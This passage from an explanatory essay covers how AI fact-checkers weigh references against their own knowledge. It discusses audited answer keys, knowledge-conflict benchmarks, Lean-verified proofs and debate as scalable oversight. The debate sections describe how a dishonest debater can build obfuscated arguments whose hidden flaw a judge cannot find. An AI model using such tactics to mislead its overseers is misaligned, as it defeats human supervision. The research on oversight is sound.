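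Trusting the latest page would be a simpler rule, but a newer page may cover a narrower question. Hu and colleagues tested how well a model does with this rule by giving it fixed sets of pages that mixed the right evidence with misleading material. On the question of who has won the most Album of the Year awards, an older page might have Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea tied with four each, which was correct until February 2024. A page from 2026 might name Taylor Swift as the record holder, but only among artists.

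| Pages given to the model | GPT-5.4 mini, correct | Qwen3.8 27B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Right evidence only | 71% | 70% |
| With outdated pages added | 65% | 64% |
| With outdated pages and pages on a slightly different question | 56% | 62% |
| With fabricated and re-dated pages as well, web addresses visible | 43% | 43% |
| The same pages, web addresses hidden | 34% | 35% |

Outdated pages alone did little damage. Scores fell more when the most recent page no longer gave the right answer, and most of all when Hu and colleagues put new dates on old pages, as some websites do to attract clicks, or wrote false pages of their own. Swapping the dates of right and outdated pages without changing the text lowered GPT-5.4 mini's score by about 7 points, so the model was relying partly on the dates. It did better when it first had to assess each page for relevance and reliability, improving from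 43% to 58% when web addresses were visible.

A publication date therefore helps show which text is current, but it does not show that the text is accurate or about the right subject. It also does not show when a document stops applying, though the document may state that separately.

### Labels open to dispute

Live search and dated evidence repair the reference for one claim at a time, and the next checker has to repeat the work. An answer key can keep its corrections. Huang and colleagues built one for AI-written research reports on this principle, after finding that a single difficult claim in such a report could take hours to check. They call the procedure Audit-then-Score. Every entry in the key holds a claim, the report it came from, a verdict and the reasons for the verdict. Each round then runs as follows:

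1. A model, the challenger, checks every claim in the key.
2. Where its verdict differs from the key's, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor, who may be a human expert or another model, compares the challenger's case with the reasons in the key and accepts the change if the new case is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new version of the key, with a log of what changed.
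5. The challenger receives its score, measured against the new version.

If the challenger gives verdict *v* on a claim and the key gives *y*ₜ in round *t*, the score is the share of claims for which *v* equals *y*ₜ₊₁. Suppose a challenger disagrees with the key on 20 of 100 claims and the auditor accepts 12 of its changes. The challenger scores 80% against the old key and 92% against the new one. An ordinary test would have counted those 12 correct verdicts as errors. But the same rule would reward a challenger that argued well for false verdicts, so the score is reliable only if the auditor can reject them.

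Huang and colleagues tested the procedure with PhD students who had published in the relevant fields, including environmental engineering, education and public health. Each student proposed research questions, AI systems wrote reports on them, and the student chose three reports to check. In the first round, the students worked without an AI checker's verdicts. In the next three rounds, they audited the verdicts of successively stronger checkers, and the researchers told them that both the checkers' answers and the students' own would contain errors.

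About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The students got 60.8% of these right on their own, then 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9% in the three rounds of auditing. Their initial score is low for specialists who had picked the reports they felt most confident about.

Most of the hidden claims were unsupported, which affects what these numbers mean. Huang and colleagues planned four unsupported claims for every supported one. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 hidden claims were errors they had planted by altering sentences from the reports. In one, they swapped the citations of two papers on antibiotic resistance genes. In another, they changed the frequency of these genes from about one per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A person who answered "unsupported" every time would have scored 84%. The students scored 60.8% unaided, well below that, and 90.9% at the end,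 seven points above it.

The scores still show that auditing an AI checker's work made the students better at catching planted errors. At the start they got 56 of the 143 tests wrong. Only 23 tests were supported claims, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. By the end they got 13 tests wrong, so they accepted at most 13 planted errors.

The students may have recognised anywhere from none to all 23 of the supported claims at the start, and from 10 to all 23 at the end. Auditing could have improved their recognition of true claims, left it unchanged or made it worse, and the overall accuracy would be the same in each case.

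Some of the improvement might come from seeing the claims again, because no group of students reviewed its answers without a checker's help. The first round of auditing suggests that most of it came from the checkers' evidence. When a student had been wrong and the checker was right, the student changed to the correct answer in about 80% of cases. When both had been wrong, which happened on 11% of the tests, no student found the right answer. Students also rejected a wrong checker's answer about four times in five.

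The cases where both the challenger and the key were wrong point to a gap in the procedure. An audit begins only when the two disagree, so an error they share remains until a better challenger catches it. A related risk is that the key could drift towards the tendencies of the models that keep correcting it. To guard against this, Huang and colleagues call for a new expert review once changes exceed 5% of the verdicts.

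Once a key exists, the procedure takes a manageable amount of expert time. Building and checking this key took more than 400 hours of expert time, but the first round accounted for about two thirds of the effort on the test set. The number of claims that needed an expert fell with each round, from 621 to 361, then 247, then 182. In a simulation, auditing three quarters of the disputes gave a final accuracy within 1.4 points of auditing all of them.

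None of this tests whether experts can recognise a true claim that goes beyond the published literature. The 23 supported claims all had explicit citations and a narrow scope, and both a model and a person had confirmed that the cited source backed them. Finding the right paper would usually settle the planted errors too. A new and correct inference from several papers would have no such source. The key's rules would label it "inconclusive" if nothing supported or refuted it, and the scoring counts "inconclusive" as "unsupported", as FActScore and VeriScore also do. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checkers review existing literature and cannot run experiments that might settle questions it leaves open.

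### When no better source exists

Every repair needs a better source, and for some claims a checker cannot find one. The cruise company's interest expense was in its accounts, but searching the open web from the claim alone did not find them. A checker also has no access to results that a research group has not yet published. If a model states such a result correctly, a live search will not find it, the dated evidence will not include it, and a challenger will have no document to submit.

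Somebody must also recognise the better source when it turns up. GPT-5.4 often had the right page and still chose a wrong answer, and the three models that read the Surgeon General's history took a change in his advice as proof that he had never given the earlier advice. A stronger auditor does not always help. Huang and colleagues found that a strong model auditing a weaker one did about as well as a weak model auditing a stronger one. They conclude that the available evidence limited the result more than the auditor's skill in judging it did.

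Repairing the reference works best for public facts whose changes are dated and recorded, such as who runs a company or which club a player plays for. It helps least when a model produces a correct finding that hasn't been published yet, because the reference can't be corrected until someone else publishes the same finding.

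## The view that the checker should weigh the reference against what it knows

A checker that can't find a better source still has to decide how far to trust the one it has. On this view, both the reference and the checker's stored knowledge are evidence about the claim. A good reference will usually outweigh what the checker knows, but the checker should accept a claim the reference contradicts if it has stronger grounds for accepting the claim than the reference provides for rejecting it.

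Suppose a model writes that a town's library opened in 1937. The checker is 95% sure that this is right, but the reference gives 1973. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

If a checker thinks a claim is 95% likely to be true, the odds are 19 to 1. A reference that is right 90% of the time contradicts 10% of true claims and 90% of false ones, so a contradiction divides the odds by nine. That leaves 19 to 9, or 68%, and the claim is still more likely true than false. If the reference is right 99% of the time, the odds fall to 19 to 99, or 16%, and the checker should reject the claim.

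In general, a contradicted claim remains more likely true than false as long as the checker's confidence in it exceeds the reference's reliability on facts of the same kind. That reliability can be low for facts that change, as in the outdated answer keys that Jiang and colleagues examined. A reference that is right only half the time shouldn't change the checker's confidence at all.

At 68% confidence in 1937, the checker should look further. If a second reference of the same quality also gives 1973, the odds for 1937 drop to 19 to 81, or 19%. If it gives 1937, they return to 19 to 1, or 95%.

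The calculation assumes that 95 of every 100 claims the checker rates at 95% are true. It also treats all wrong answers alike, although some mistakes are much more common. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which an answer counts for less if the source often gives it by mistake. For example, a typist can easily turn 1937 into 1973. Suppose one in five of the reference's wrong dates swaps the last two digits, while the checker spreads its 5% doubt evenly over fifty other years. The checker should then stay about 95% sure of 1937.

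### When the checker and the reference share their errors

The assumption most likely to fail is that the checker and the reference make mistakes independently. Language models are trained on Wikipedia and the many pages that copy it, so a single mistake there can end up in both the reference and the checker's stored knowledge.

If the checker's verdict is right on 950 of 1,000 claims and the reference is right on 900, the outcome depends on how many errors they share.

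| Errors in common | Both wrong | Disagreements | Checker right when they disagree | Both wrong, as a share of agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those expected by chance | 5 | 140 | 68% | 0.6% |
| Half of the checker's errors | 25 | 100 | 75% | 2.8% |
| All of the checker's errors | 50 | 50 | 100% | 5.3% |

Shared errors make disagreements rarer and make the side that is more reliable overall more likely to be right when they occur. Here that side is the checker, but it would be the reference if the reference had been right 990 times. The harm is that agreement becomes weaker evidence. Agreement is close to proof when errors are independent, but if the reference repeats all of the checker's errors, a claim they agree on is about 95% likely to be correct, the same as before the checker opened the reference.

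The table also assumes that the checker's track record holds for the claims in dispute, which it won't if a page has changed since the checker learned from it. If the checker knows the library's date only from an old copy of the page, and an editor has since corrected the page, its memory is no evidence against the new version. It should start instead from the probability it would have given the claim without the old copy. If that probability was 50%, a contradicting reference that is right 90% of the time would lower it to 10%.

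References can share errors with each other too. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of *k* sources have a correlation of *ρ*, the sources are worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. Five websites whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more sites with the same correlation could never bring the total above 2.

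### Early experiments

Early researchers of knowledge conflicts, in which a document contradicts a model's stored knowledge, assumed that the model should follow the document. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model had answered correctly from a passage and changed the answer in the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but the model still answered "Germany".

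Their "memorization ratio" is the number of original answers divided by the total number of original and substitute answers. On questions like those in the training data, it rose from under 15% to at least 50% as the models grew to 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Longpre and colleagues treated this as a fault. Training on altered passages cut the ratio from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and improved accuracy on unfamiliar questions with genuine passages. A model trained this way would follow a correction, but it would also follow the passage about Taiwan.

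Swapping a name often leaves a passage that makes little sense, which may be why models resisted the altered passages. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, had ChatGPT write new, coherent passages supporting the opposing answer. GPT-4 kept its original answer only 9% of the time when it saw two of these passages and nothing else. It kept its answer 65% of the time when it saw one passage supporting each answer, and 50% of the time when two passages opposed its answer and one supported it.

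Equally good passages for and against a belief cancel out under Bayes' rule, so a reasoner should keep its original belief after reading both. Xie and colleagues call it confirmation bias when a model does this, but a better criticism is that the supporting passage added no evidence. It was the model's own stored knowledge, written out in an earlier step, though the model may have had no way to detect that.

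In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested conflicts in which only the document was right and others in which only the model's memory was right. They asked six models 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and altered the documents by varying amounts. From memory, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation. The genuine document gave 30 mg, and GPT-4o accepted the correction. It also accepted 45 mg from an altered document, but it rejected 300 mg. Overall, when GPT-4o was right and the document was wrong, it switched to the document's answer 61% of the time.

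Wu and colleagues then used the model's confidence to choose between the two answers. A language model assigns a probability to each word or word fragment it writes. The researchers averaged these probabilities for the answer given without the document and for the answer given with it, and kept the answer with the higher average. A refined version first ranks each average against those of other answers given under the same condition, with or without a document, because the two sets of probabilities have very different distributions.

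| GPT-4o's method | Correct | Followed a wrong document | Kept a wrong answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the document | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Higher average probability | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Higher rank | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

Whether this helps in practice depends on how often documents are wrong. The table gives equal weight to the two kinds of conflict, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their documents contain more errors than usual. When only the model's memory was right, ranking cut the rate of following the document from 61% to 21%. When only the document was right, ranking raised the rate of following the memory from 4% to 17%. At these rates, ranking does more good than harm only if the document is the wrong one in more than about a quarter of conflicts. The method compares the model's confidence in the two answers but ignores how reliable the reference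 is, and Bayes' rule requires taking that into account.

### How the task changes reliance on documents

Wu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 followed documents less often when the prompt let it use its own judgment than when the prompt told it to stick strictly to the text. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, studied this more systematically by keeping the facts the same and changing the task. When models only had to copy a sentence from a passage, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted what they knew.

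Contradictions mattered much more when the task required knowledge. When GPT-5.2 was told to answer from its own knowledge and treat the passage as a distraction, it scored 89% with passages that agreed with that knowledge, 72% with passages that contradicted it implausibly and 34% with passages that contradicted it plausibly. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. Telling the model which source to use therefore did not stop the other source from affecting its answers.

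Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a contradictory passage several times led models to rely on it about as much as adding an explanation of why their own belief was wrong, and sometimes more. A checker that reads five copies of one news agency report may likewise give it too much weight.

When grading, a checker can end up answering a different question from the one in the prompt. Sun and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4o compared answers with a key. The question was whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the key was "Yes". The answer agreed but repeated a passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil on the tooth, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. Sun and colleagues count this as a failure, since the task was only to compare the answer with the key, but most people who asked about a toothache would want the checker to object.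 Whether the checker should use its own knowledge depends on which of these jobs the developer wants it to do. That choice also matters for the 2026 experiments with swapped answer keys, incomplete records and outdated documents.

### PAVE

A test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation), introduced in June 2026 in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, measures how models weigh evidence when they act as checkers. It has three steps:

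1. The model judges a claim several times without any evidence. If it gives the same verdict every time, it counts as confident, and otherwise as uncertain. Comparing its verdict with the correct label then puts it in one of four states: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain and right, or uncertain and wrong.
2. If the model was wrong, it sees correct evidence. The correction rate is the share of these cases in which it changes to the right verdict.
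3. If the model was right, it sees false evidence, which GPT-4o produced by changing details or meaning in the original. The persistence rate is the share of these cases in which the model keeps the right verdict.

The two rates combine into a single score:

Margin = correction rate + persistence rate − 1

A checker that accepts all evidence has a correction rate of 1 and a persistence rate of 0, so its Margin is 0. A checker that ignores all evidence also scores 0, with the rates reversed. A positive Margin means correct evidence changes the checker's judgment more often than false evidence does, and a negative Margin means the opposite.

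The researchers tested seven models on claims from three fact-checking collections.

| Checker | Persistence, confident | Correction, confident | Persistence, uncertain | Correction, uncertain | Published Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 72% | 41% | 44% | 67% | +0.235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% | 49% | 60% | +0.085 |
| Phi-4 | 49% | 43% | 49% | 59% | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% | 61% | 47% | −0.115 |
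| Mistral-7B | 72% | 26% | 56% | 27% | −0.190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% | 25% | 58% | −0.521 |
| Llama3-8B | 30% | 31% | 33% | 40% | −0.661 |

The published Margins add the score for confident verdicts to the score for uncertain ones, which makes the differences look larger. DeepSeek-v3's +0.235 is the sum of 0.125 and 0.110, and Llama3-8B's −0.661 is the sum of −0.393 and −0.268. Gemini's positive result comes entirely from claims it was uncertain about.

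A model's accuracy from memory poorly predicted how well it handled evidence. Without evidence, Qwen3-32B judged 88% of claims correctly and DeepSeek-v3 only 64%. False evidence lowered Qwen's accuracy by 43 percentage points and DeepSeek's by 19, leaving them about equally accurate.

None of the seven models is current at the end of 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Size seems to help, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, tested separately, had a Margin of 0.50. The results still show that a developer can't assume a checker responds more to good evidence than to bad.

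PAVE also includes 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training, all of which the models had judged wrongly without evidence. Given correct evidence, Llama3-8B changed 95% of its confident verdicts and Phi-4 only 24%. But because the evidence was always correct, a checker that believed anything it read would have scored 100%. Llama3-8B's low persistence on the other claims suggests that credulity explains much of its success here.

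### Choosing the more stable answer

The same researchers propose a way to settle conflicts without retraining the model. The checker judges the claim five times from memory and five times with the evidence, and each run gives a probability *p* that the claim is true. The method measures how much the runs disagree, using the entropy *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when *p* is one half:

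disagreement = *H*(average *p*) − average *H*(*p*)

The disagreement is 0 if every run gives the same probability and 1 if half the runs give 0 and half give 1. If adding the evidence raises the disagreement by more than a threshold of about 0.06 to 0.08, the method uses the verdict from memory. Otherwise it uses the verdict reached with the evidence. For one claim about arrested high school students and graduation, disagreement was 0.001 from memory and 0.224 with contradictory evidence, so the method discarded the evidence and kept the verdict from memory, which was correct.

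The method had the highest overall accuracy on four of six models, 0.14 to 6.58 percentage points ahead of the next best approach. Another approach was more accurate on Phi-4 and Gemini. The method's accuracy was 57 to 63% when half the evidence was correct and half false. Guessing would have scored about 50% on these true-or-false claims, so the method leaves most of the problem unsolved.

### The confidently wrong checker

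The main objection to weighing is that a confident but wrong checker will overrule good evidence. In PAVE's main test, models that were confident but wrong accepted correct evidence only 25 to 44% of the time and otherwise kept their wrong verdict. Every model accepted correct evidence more often when it was wrong but uncertain, at rates of 27 to 67%.

Some resistance is reasonable, since a reasoner with good grounds for confidence should be harder to persuade. But when these models were confident, they were often right much less than 95% of the time. DeepSeek-v3 was confident about 93% of the claims and right on only 65% of those. Starting from 65%, a contradiction from a reference that is right 90% of the time should lower the probability that a claim is true to 17%. Qwen3-32B was right on 89% of its confident verdicts, and the same contradiction should lower that probability to 46%, so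 neither model's confidence would justify overruling such a reference.

Choosing the more stable answer doesn't solve this problem, because a checker can be consistently wrong. Suppose it calls a true claim false in all five runs from memory, but calls it true in three of five when given correct evidence. The evidence raises the disagreement between runs from 0 to almost 1, so the method discards the evidence and returns the wrong verdict.

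Models can also give their own beliefs too little weight. Kawada and Kellis gave nine open models arithmetic problems together with a proposed answer, such as 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. In effect, the models raised their original odds to a power between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. A checker that did this with odds of 19 to 1, but gave the reference its proper weight, would be 17 to 43% sure of the library's date instead of 68%, and so would wrongly side with the reference.

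The models in that study were most easily misled by wrong answers they were already likely to give. A reference with a checker's typical mistakes is therefore more dangerous than one with the same number of random mistakes. In logic puzzles, models that had rejected a proposed wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100% of the time when asked to solve the puzzle.

The strongest recent models can do the arithmetic when given the numbers. Shao and colleagues gave models six reports from two sources and told them how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source were related. They then told the models to count each source only once. In one set of 744 cases, the reports were independent, so following the instruction meant ignoring useful evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it every time, and their estimates got worse by almost exactly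 as much as a perfect reasoner's would have under the same rule. Their estimates before the instruction must therefore have been nearly perfect. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, likewise conclude that current models with suitable tools could already make complex updates to their beliefs.

Nobody supplies those numbers in ordinary fact-checking, and models may not use them well when they have them. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) reports that models relied on how recent information was more consistently than on explicit statements about its reliability. A developer could instead measure how often the checker is right at each level of confidence and how often the reference is right on each kind of fact, then do the calculation outside the model. That would answer much of the objection about confidently wrong checkers, because a checker with DeepSeek-v3's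 record would count as 65% sure no matter how confident it was. But these measurements require a sample of similar claims that people have already checked by other means. There may be no such sample for new scientific results, and then nobody can tell whether a checker that reports 95% confidence is right 95% of the time.

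## The view that a judge can rule without a reference

Checking an answer can take far less knowledge than finding it. Finding the two primes that multiply to 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 gives that number. They don't need a list of factors, which could be outdated or wrong. Supporters of the fourth view want a judge, meaning a person or model that rules on a whole answer or between arguments, to rely on such checks where they exist. For other questions, they propose procedures in which AI models expose each other's mistakes.

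### Proofs that a machine can check

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved a result about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The method in use since 1965 takes about *N* log *N* operations for *N* samples, and whether any method could take fewer was a long-standing open question. OpenAI put the minimum at about *N* times the square root of log *N*. Maier (2026) explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* that the result counts each weighted sum of two earlier values as one operation and leaves out other work, such as moving data, so phones and MRI scanners will keep using the old method.

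No reference could have confirmed this claim on the day it appeared, because textbooks could only describe the question as open. But OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Every Lean proof has to pass through a small program called the kernel, which tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the kernel as the trusted core of the system. The kernel doesn't use any mathematical literature, and its result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.

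Within a day, a blogger called Ikesan had rebuilt the proof on an Apple computer in about four hours. The proof contained no unfinished steps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Ikesan also tried a false version of the statement, with an exponent of 1/3, and the check rejected it.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would accept a disproof, and a reader who saw only the theorem's name might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

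This part is easy for the Fourier transform, because the formal statement is short and Maier found that it matches the paper, but it can be much harder. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers included Lean code for about 290 theorems, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

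A valid Lean proof may also differ from the written argument it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The Lean check supports the formal theorem, but it doesn't show that the written proof is correct.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because the kernel had skipped a check. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that his team pushed a fix one hour after the bug was reported. A week-old version of an independent checker had also accepted the file because of an unrelated bug. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now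 comes with four additional checkers, one of which has a formal proof of its own consistency.

Most factual claims can't be proved this way. A proof starts from axioms and definitions, and you can't derive who runs PayPal from those alone. Someone could add the premise that the company's announcement is genuine and derive the answer from it, but the announcement would then be a reference that somebody has to trust.

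### Random checks on a single model

A judge can sometimes get strong evidence without a full proof by checking details at random. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for conflicts. She picks one of its *J* requirements at random, such as a speaker's hours or the use of a room, and checks it against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, she will find it with probability at least 1/*J*, no matter how persuasively a model defends the schedule.

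The number of checks she needs depends on how common conflicts are. If a share *c* of the requirements conflict, a bad schedule passes *k* random checks with probability (1 − *c*)*ᵏ*. When a fifth of the requirements conflict, 14 checks bring this below 5%, whether the schedule has 50 requirements or 5,000. When only one of 100 requirements conflicts, she would need 299 random checks, so checking all 100 would be quicker.

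A random check can catch errors in some calculations. Freivalds' method tests whether *C* is the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), *A* and *B*. It multiplies *B* by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times the same column. A wrong product passes at most half the time, even if only one entry is wrong, so it passes five independent checks at most about 3% of the time.

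Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking. Their protocol rejects a claim as soon as one check fails, so each extra check adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. If the organiser does each of 14 checks correctly 98% of the time, she could reject a perfect schedule in up to 25% of cases. Other protocols for a single model, including one that Chen and colleagues published in 2026, treat the human's occasional judgments as correct by definition.

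In simulations on hard exam questions, Zhang and colleagues replaced the person with a second model. Answers left unrevised after the second model's questions were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. The protocol's guarantee applies only when the chance that a question will expose an error is known, and it isn't known for a model's free-form questions.

In consultancy, a judge questions a single model that argues for an answer. Researchers use this procedure mainly as a baseline for debate. A consultant that defends a wrong answer can choose which facts to bring up, and a judge who doesn't know the subject may not think to ask about the others.

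### Debate

Debate adds a second model with a reason to bring those facts up. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out these rules:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, for example the model that "said the most useful true thing".
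5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best way to win is to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater picks the point most likely to defeat the other's last one.

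Their mathematical example is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the count between the numbers below 50 and the rest. Her two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one to split again.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 26 | 25 |
| 50–99 | 11 | 10 |
| 75–99 | 5 | 4 |
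| 88–99 | 3 | 2 |
| 88–93 | 2 | 1 |
| 91–93 | 1 | 0 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and notice that 91 is 7 × 13. The same procedure would take about 40 splits for the primes below a trillion.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the judge with a program *H* whose running time grows only polynomially, for instance with the square or cube of the problem's size. Working alone, *H* can solve the class of problems called P. With one adviser who supplies an answer for it to check, it can handle NP, which includes problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify. With a debate, the question *q* gets the answer "yes" exactly when

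∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

In words, Alice has an opening statement and an answer to every reply Bob could make, so that *H* eventually rules for her. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns is one example. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge needs to look at very little of the transcript, because the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

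The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The judge can have much less computing power, but it must apply its procedure without error, and the designer may choose a procedure that suits the problem. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave open whether people judge well enough for it to apply to them.

A judge may already believe Alice's false opening statement, and Bob's reply may rest on premises that the judge rejects. Some questions require the judge to combine many pieces of weak evidence, but a debate follows a single line of argument. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught in a lie, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) points out that a judge can't always tell whether a debater has lied.

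Irving and colleagues are more hopeful about technical language. Suppose the debaters agree that a certain "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and that left adjoints and forgetful functors are both unique. A judge who has never seen these terms can still conclude that the free functor is unique.

But reasoning can't supply a missing observation. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. To settle who runs PayPal, one of them would eventually have to produce evidence the other couldn't dismiss as fake, such as a page on the company's website. Debate can narrow what the judge has to look up, but the judge still needs a reference.

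### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* illustrates this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a factoring challenge. The honest debater says the number has prime factors smaller than itself and supports this with a standard test for primes. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no such factor below *X* and none above *X*, and therefore has none.

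The honest debater knows that at least one of the two statements is false, but not which one. Knowing which would reveal information about the factors, and repeating the trick would amount to factoring the number. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this example, because one argument is so much simpler than the other. They could not find a similar solution for the physics questions they used in debates between people.

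They call these obfuscated arguments. To build one, the dishonest debater repeatedly picks a substantial supporting claim that would have about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion were false. After enough rounds, the argument probably contains a false claim strong enough to support the conclusion, but neither debater knows where it is. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. Otherwise, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as in an honest argument.

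The PSPACE theorem avoids the problem because it assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with ordinary debaters, a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to search or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. Experts know many things for which no such argument exists, because they rely on concepts and intuitions built up through experience.

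One reply is to stop requiring the honest debater to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability. Alice must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find an error, Bob wins.

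In the RSA-2048 case, Bob could give each of the dishonest debater's two statements a 50% chance. The conclusion needs both to be true, so these odds don't support it. To object, Alice would have to say which statement deserves more than 50%, and like Bob, she doesn't know.

This method puts true claims with fragile arguments at a disadvantage. Suppose a true conclusion depends on 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the chance that they all hold drops to 37%, and Alice may be unable to show that any single 99% is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims must not have a large effect on the conclusion. A programmer might meet this condition with overlapping tests, so that doubt about any one test has little effect on the conclusion.

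If Alice has a stable argument made of solvable parts, she can win against any dishonest estimator. If her claim is false, an honest Bob can win on average with computing effort comparable to hers, whether or not her argument is stable. To guard against accepting false claims, the protocol allows true claims to be rejected if they have only fragile arguments. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem. Both guarantees treat the human judge's rulings on the final small questions as the truth, so they don't cover a judge who gets those wrong.

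### What a novice can learn about two experts

When a judge can't follow the argument, it may still be possible to judge the people or models making it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman examined this problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), in which a novice has to choose between two experts who disagree. He identified five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give and how they answer each other
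- whether other experts agree with them
- what third parties say about their expertise, including through degrees and other credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman was cautious about judging experts by their arguments. A novice who can't tell whether a premise is true may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Answering them all is some evidence of expertise, but it may only show that the expert is a practised debater.

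He was also cautious about relying on how many people agree. A guru's followers add support to the guru's claim only if they would sometimes notice a mistake and object. If they repeat whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing, as with references that share their errors.

An expert's track record can be a novice's best evidence, because the novice can later check some claims that they can't check when the expert makes them. A novice can't check an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse but can look at the sky on the day. An expert whose past predictions came true has earned some trust on questions that the novice can't test yet.

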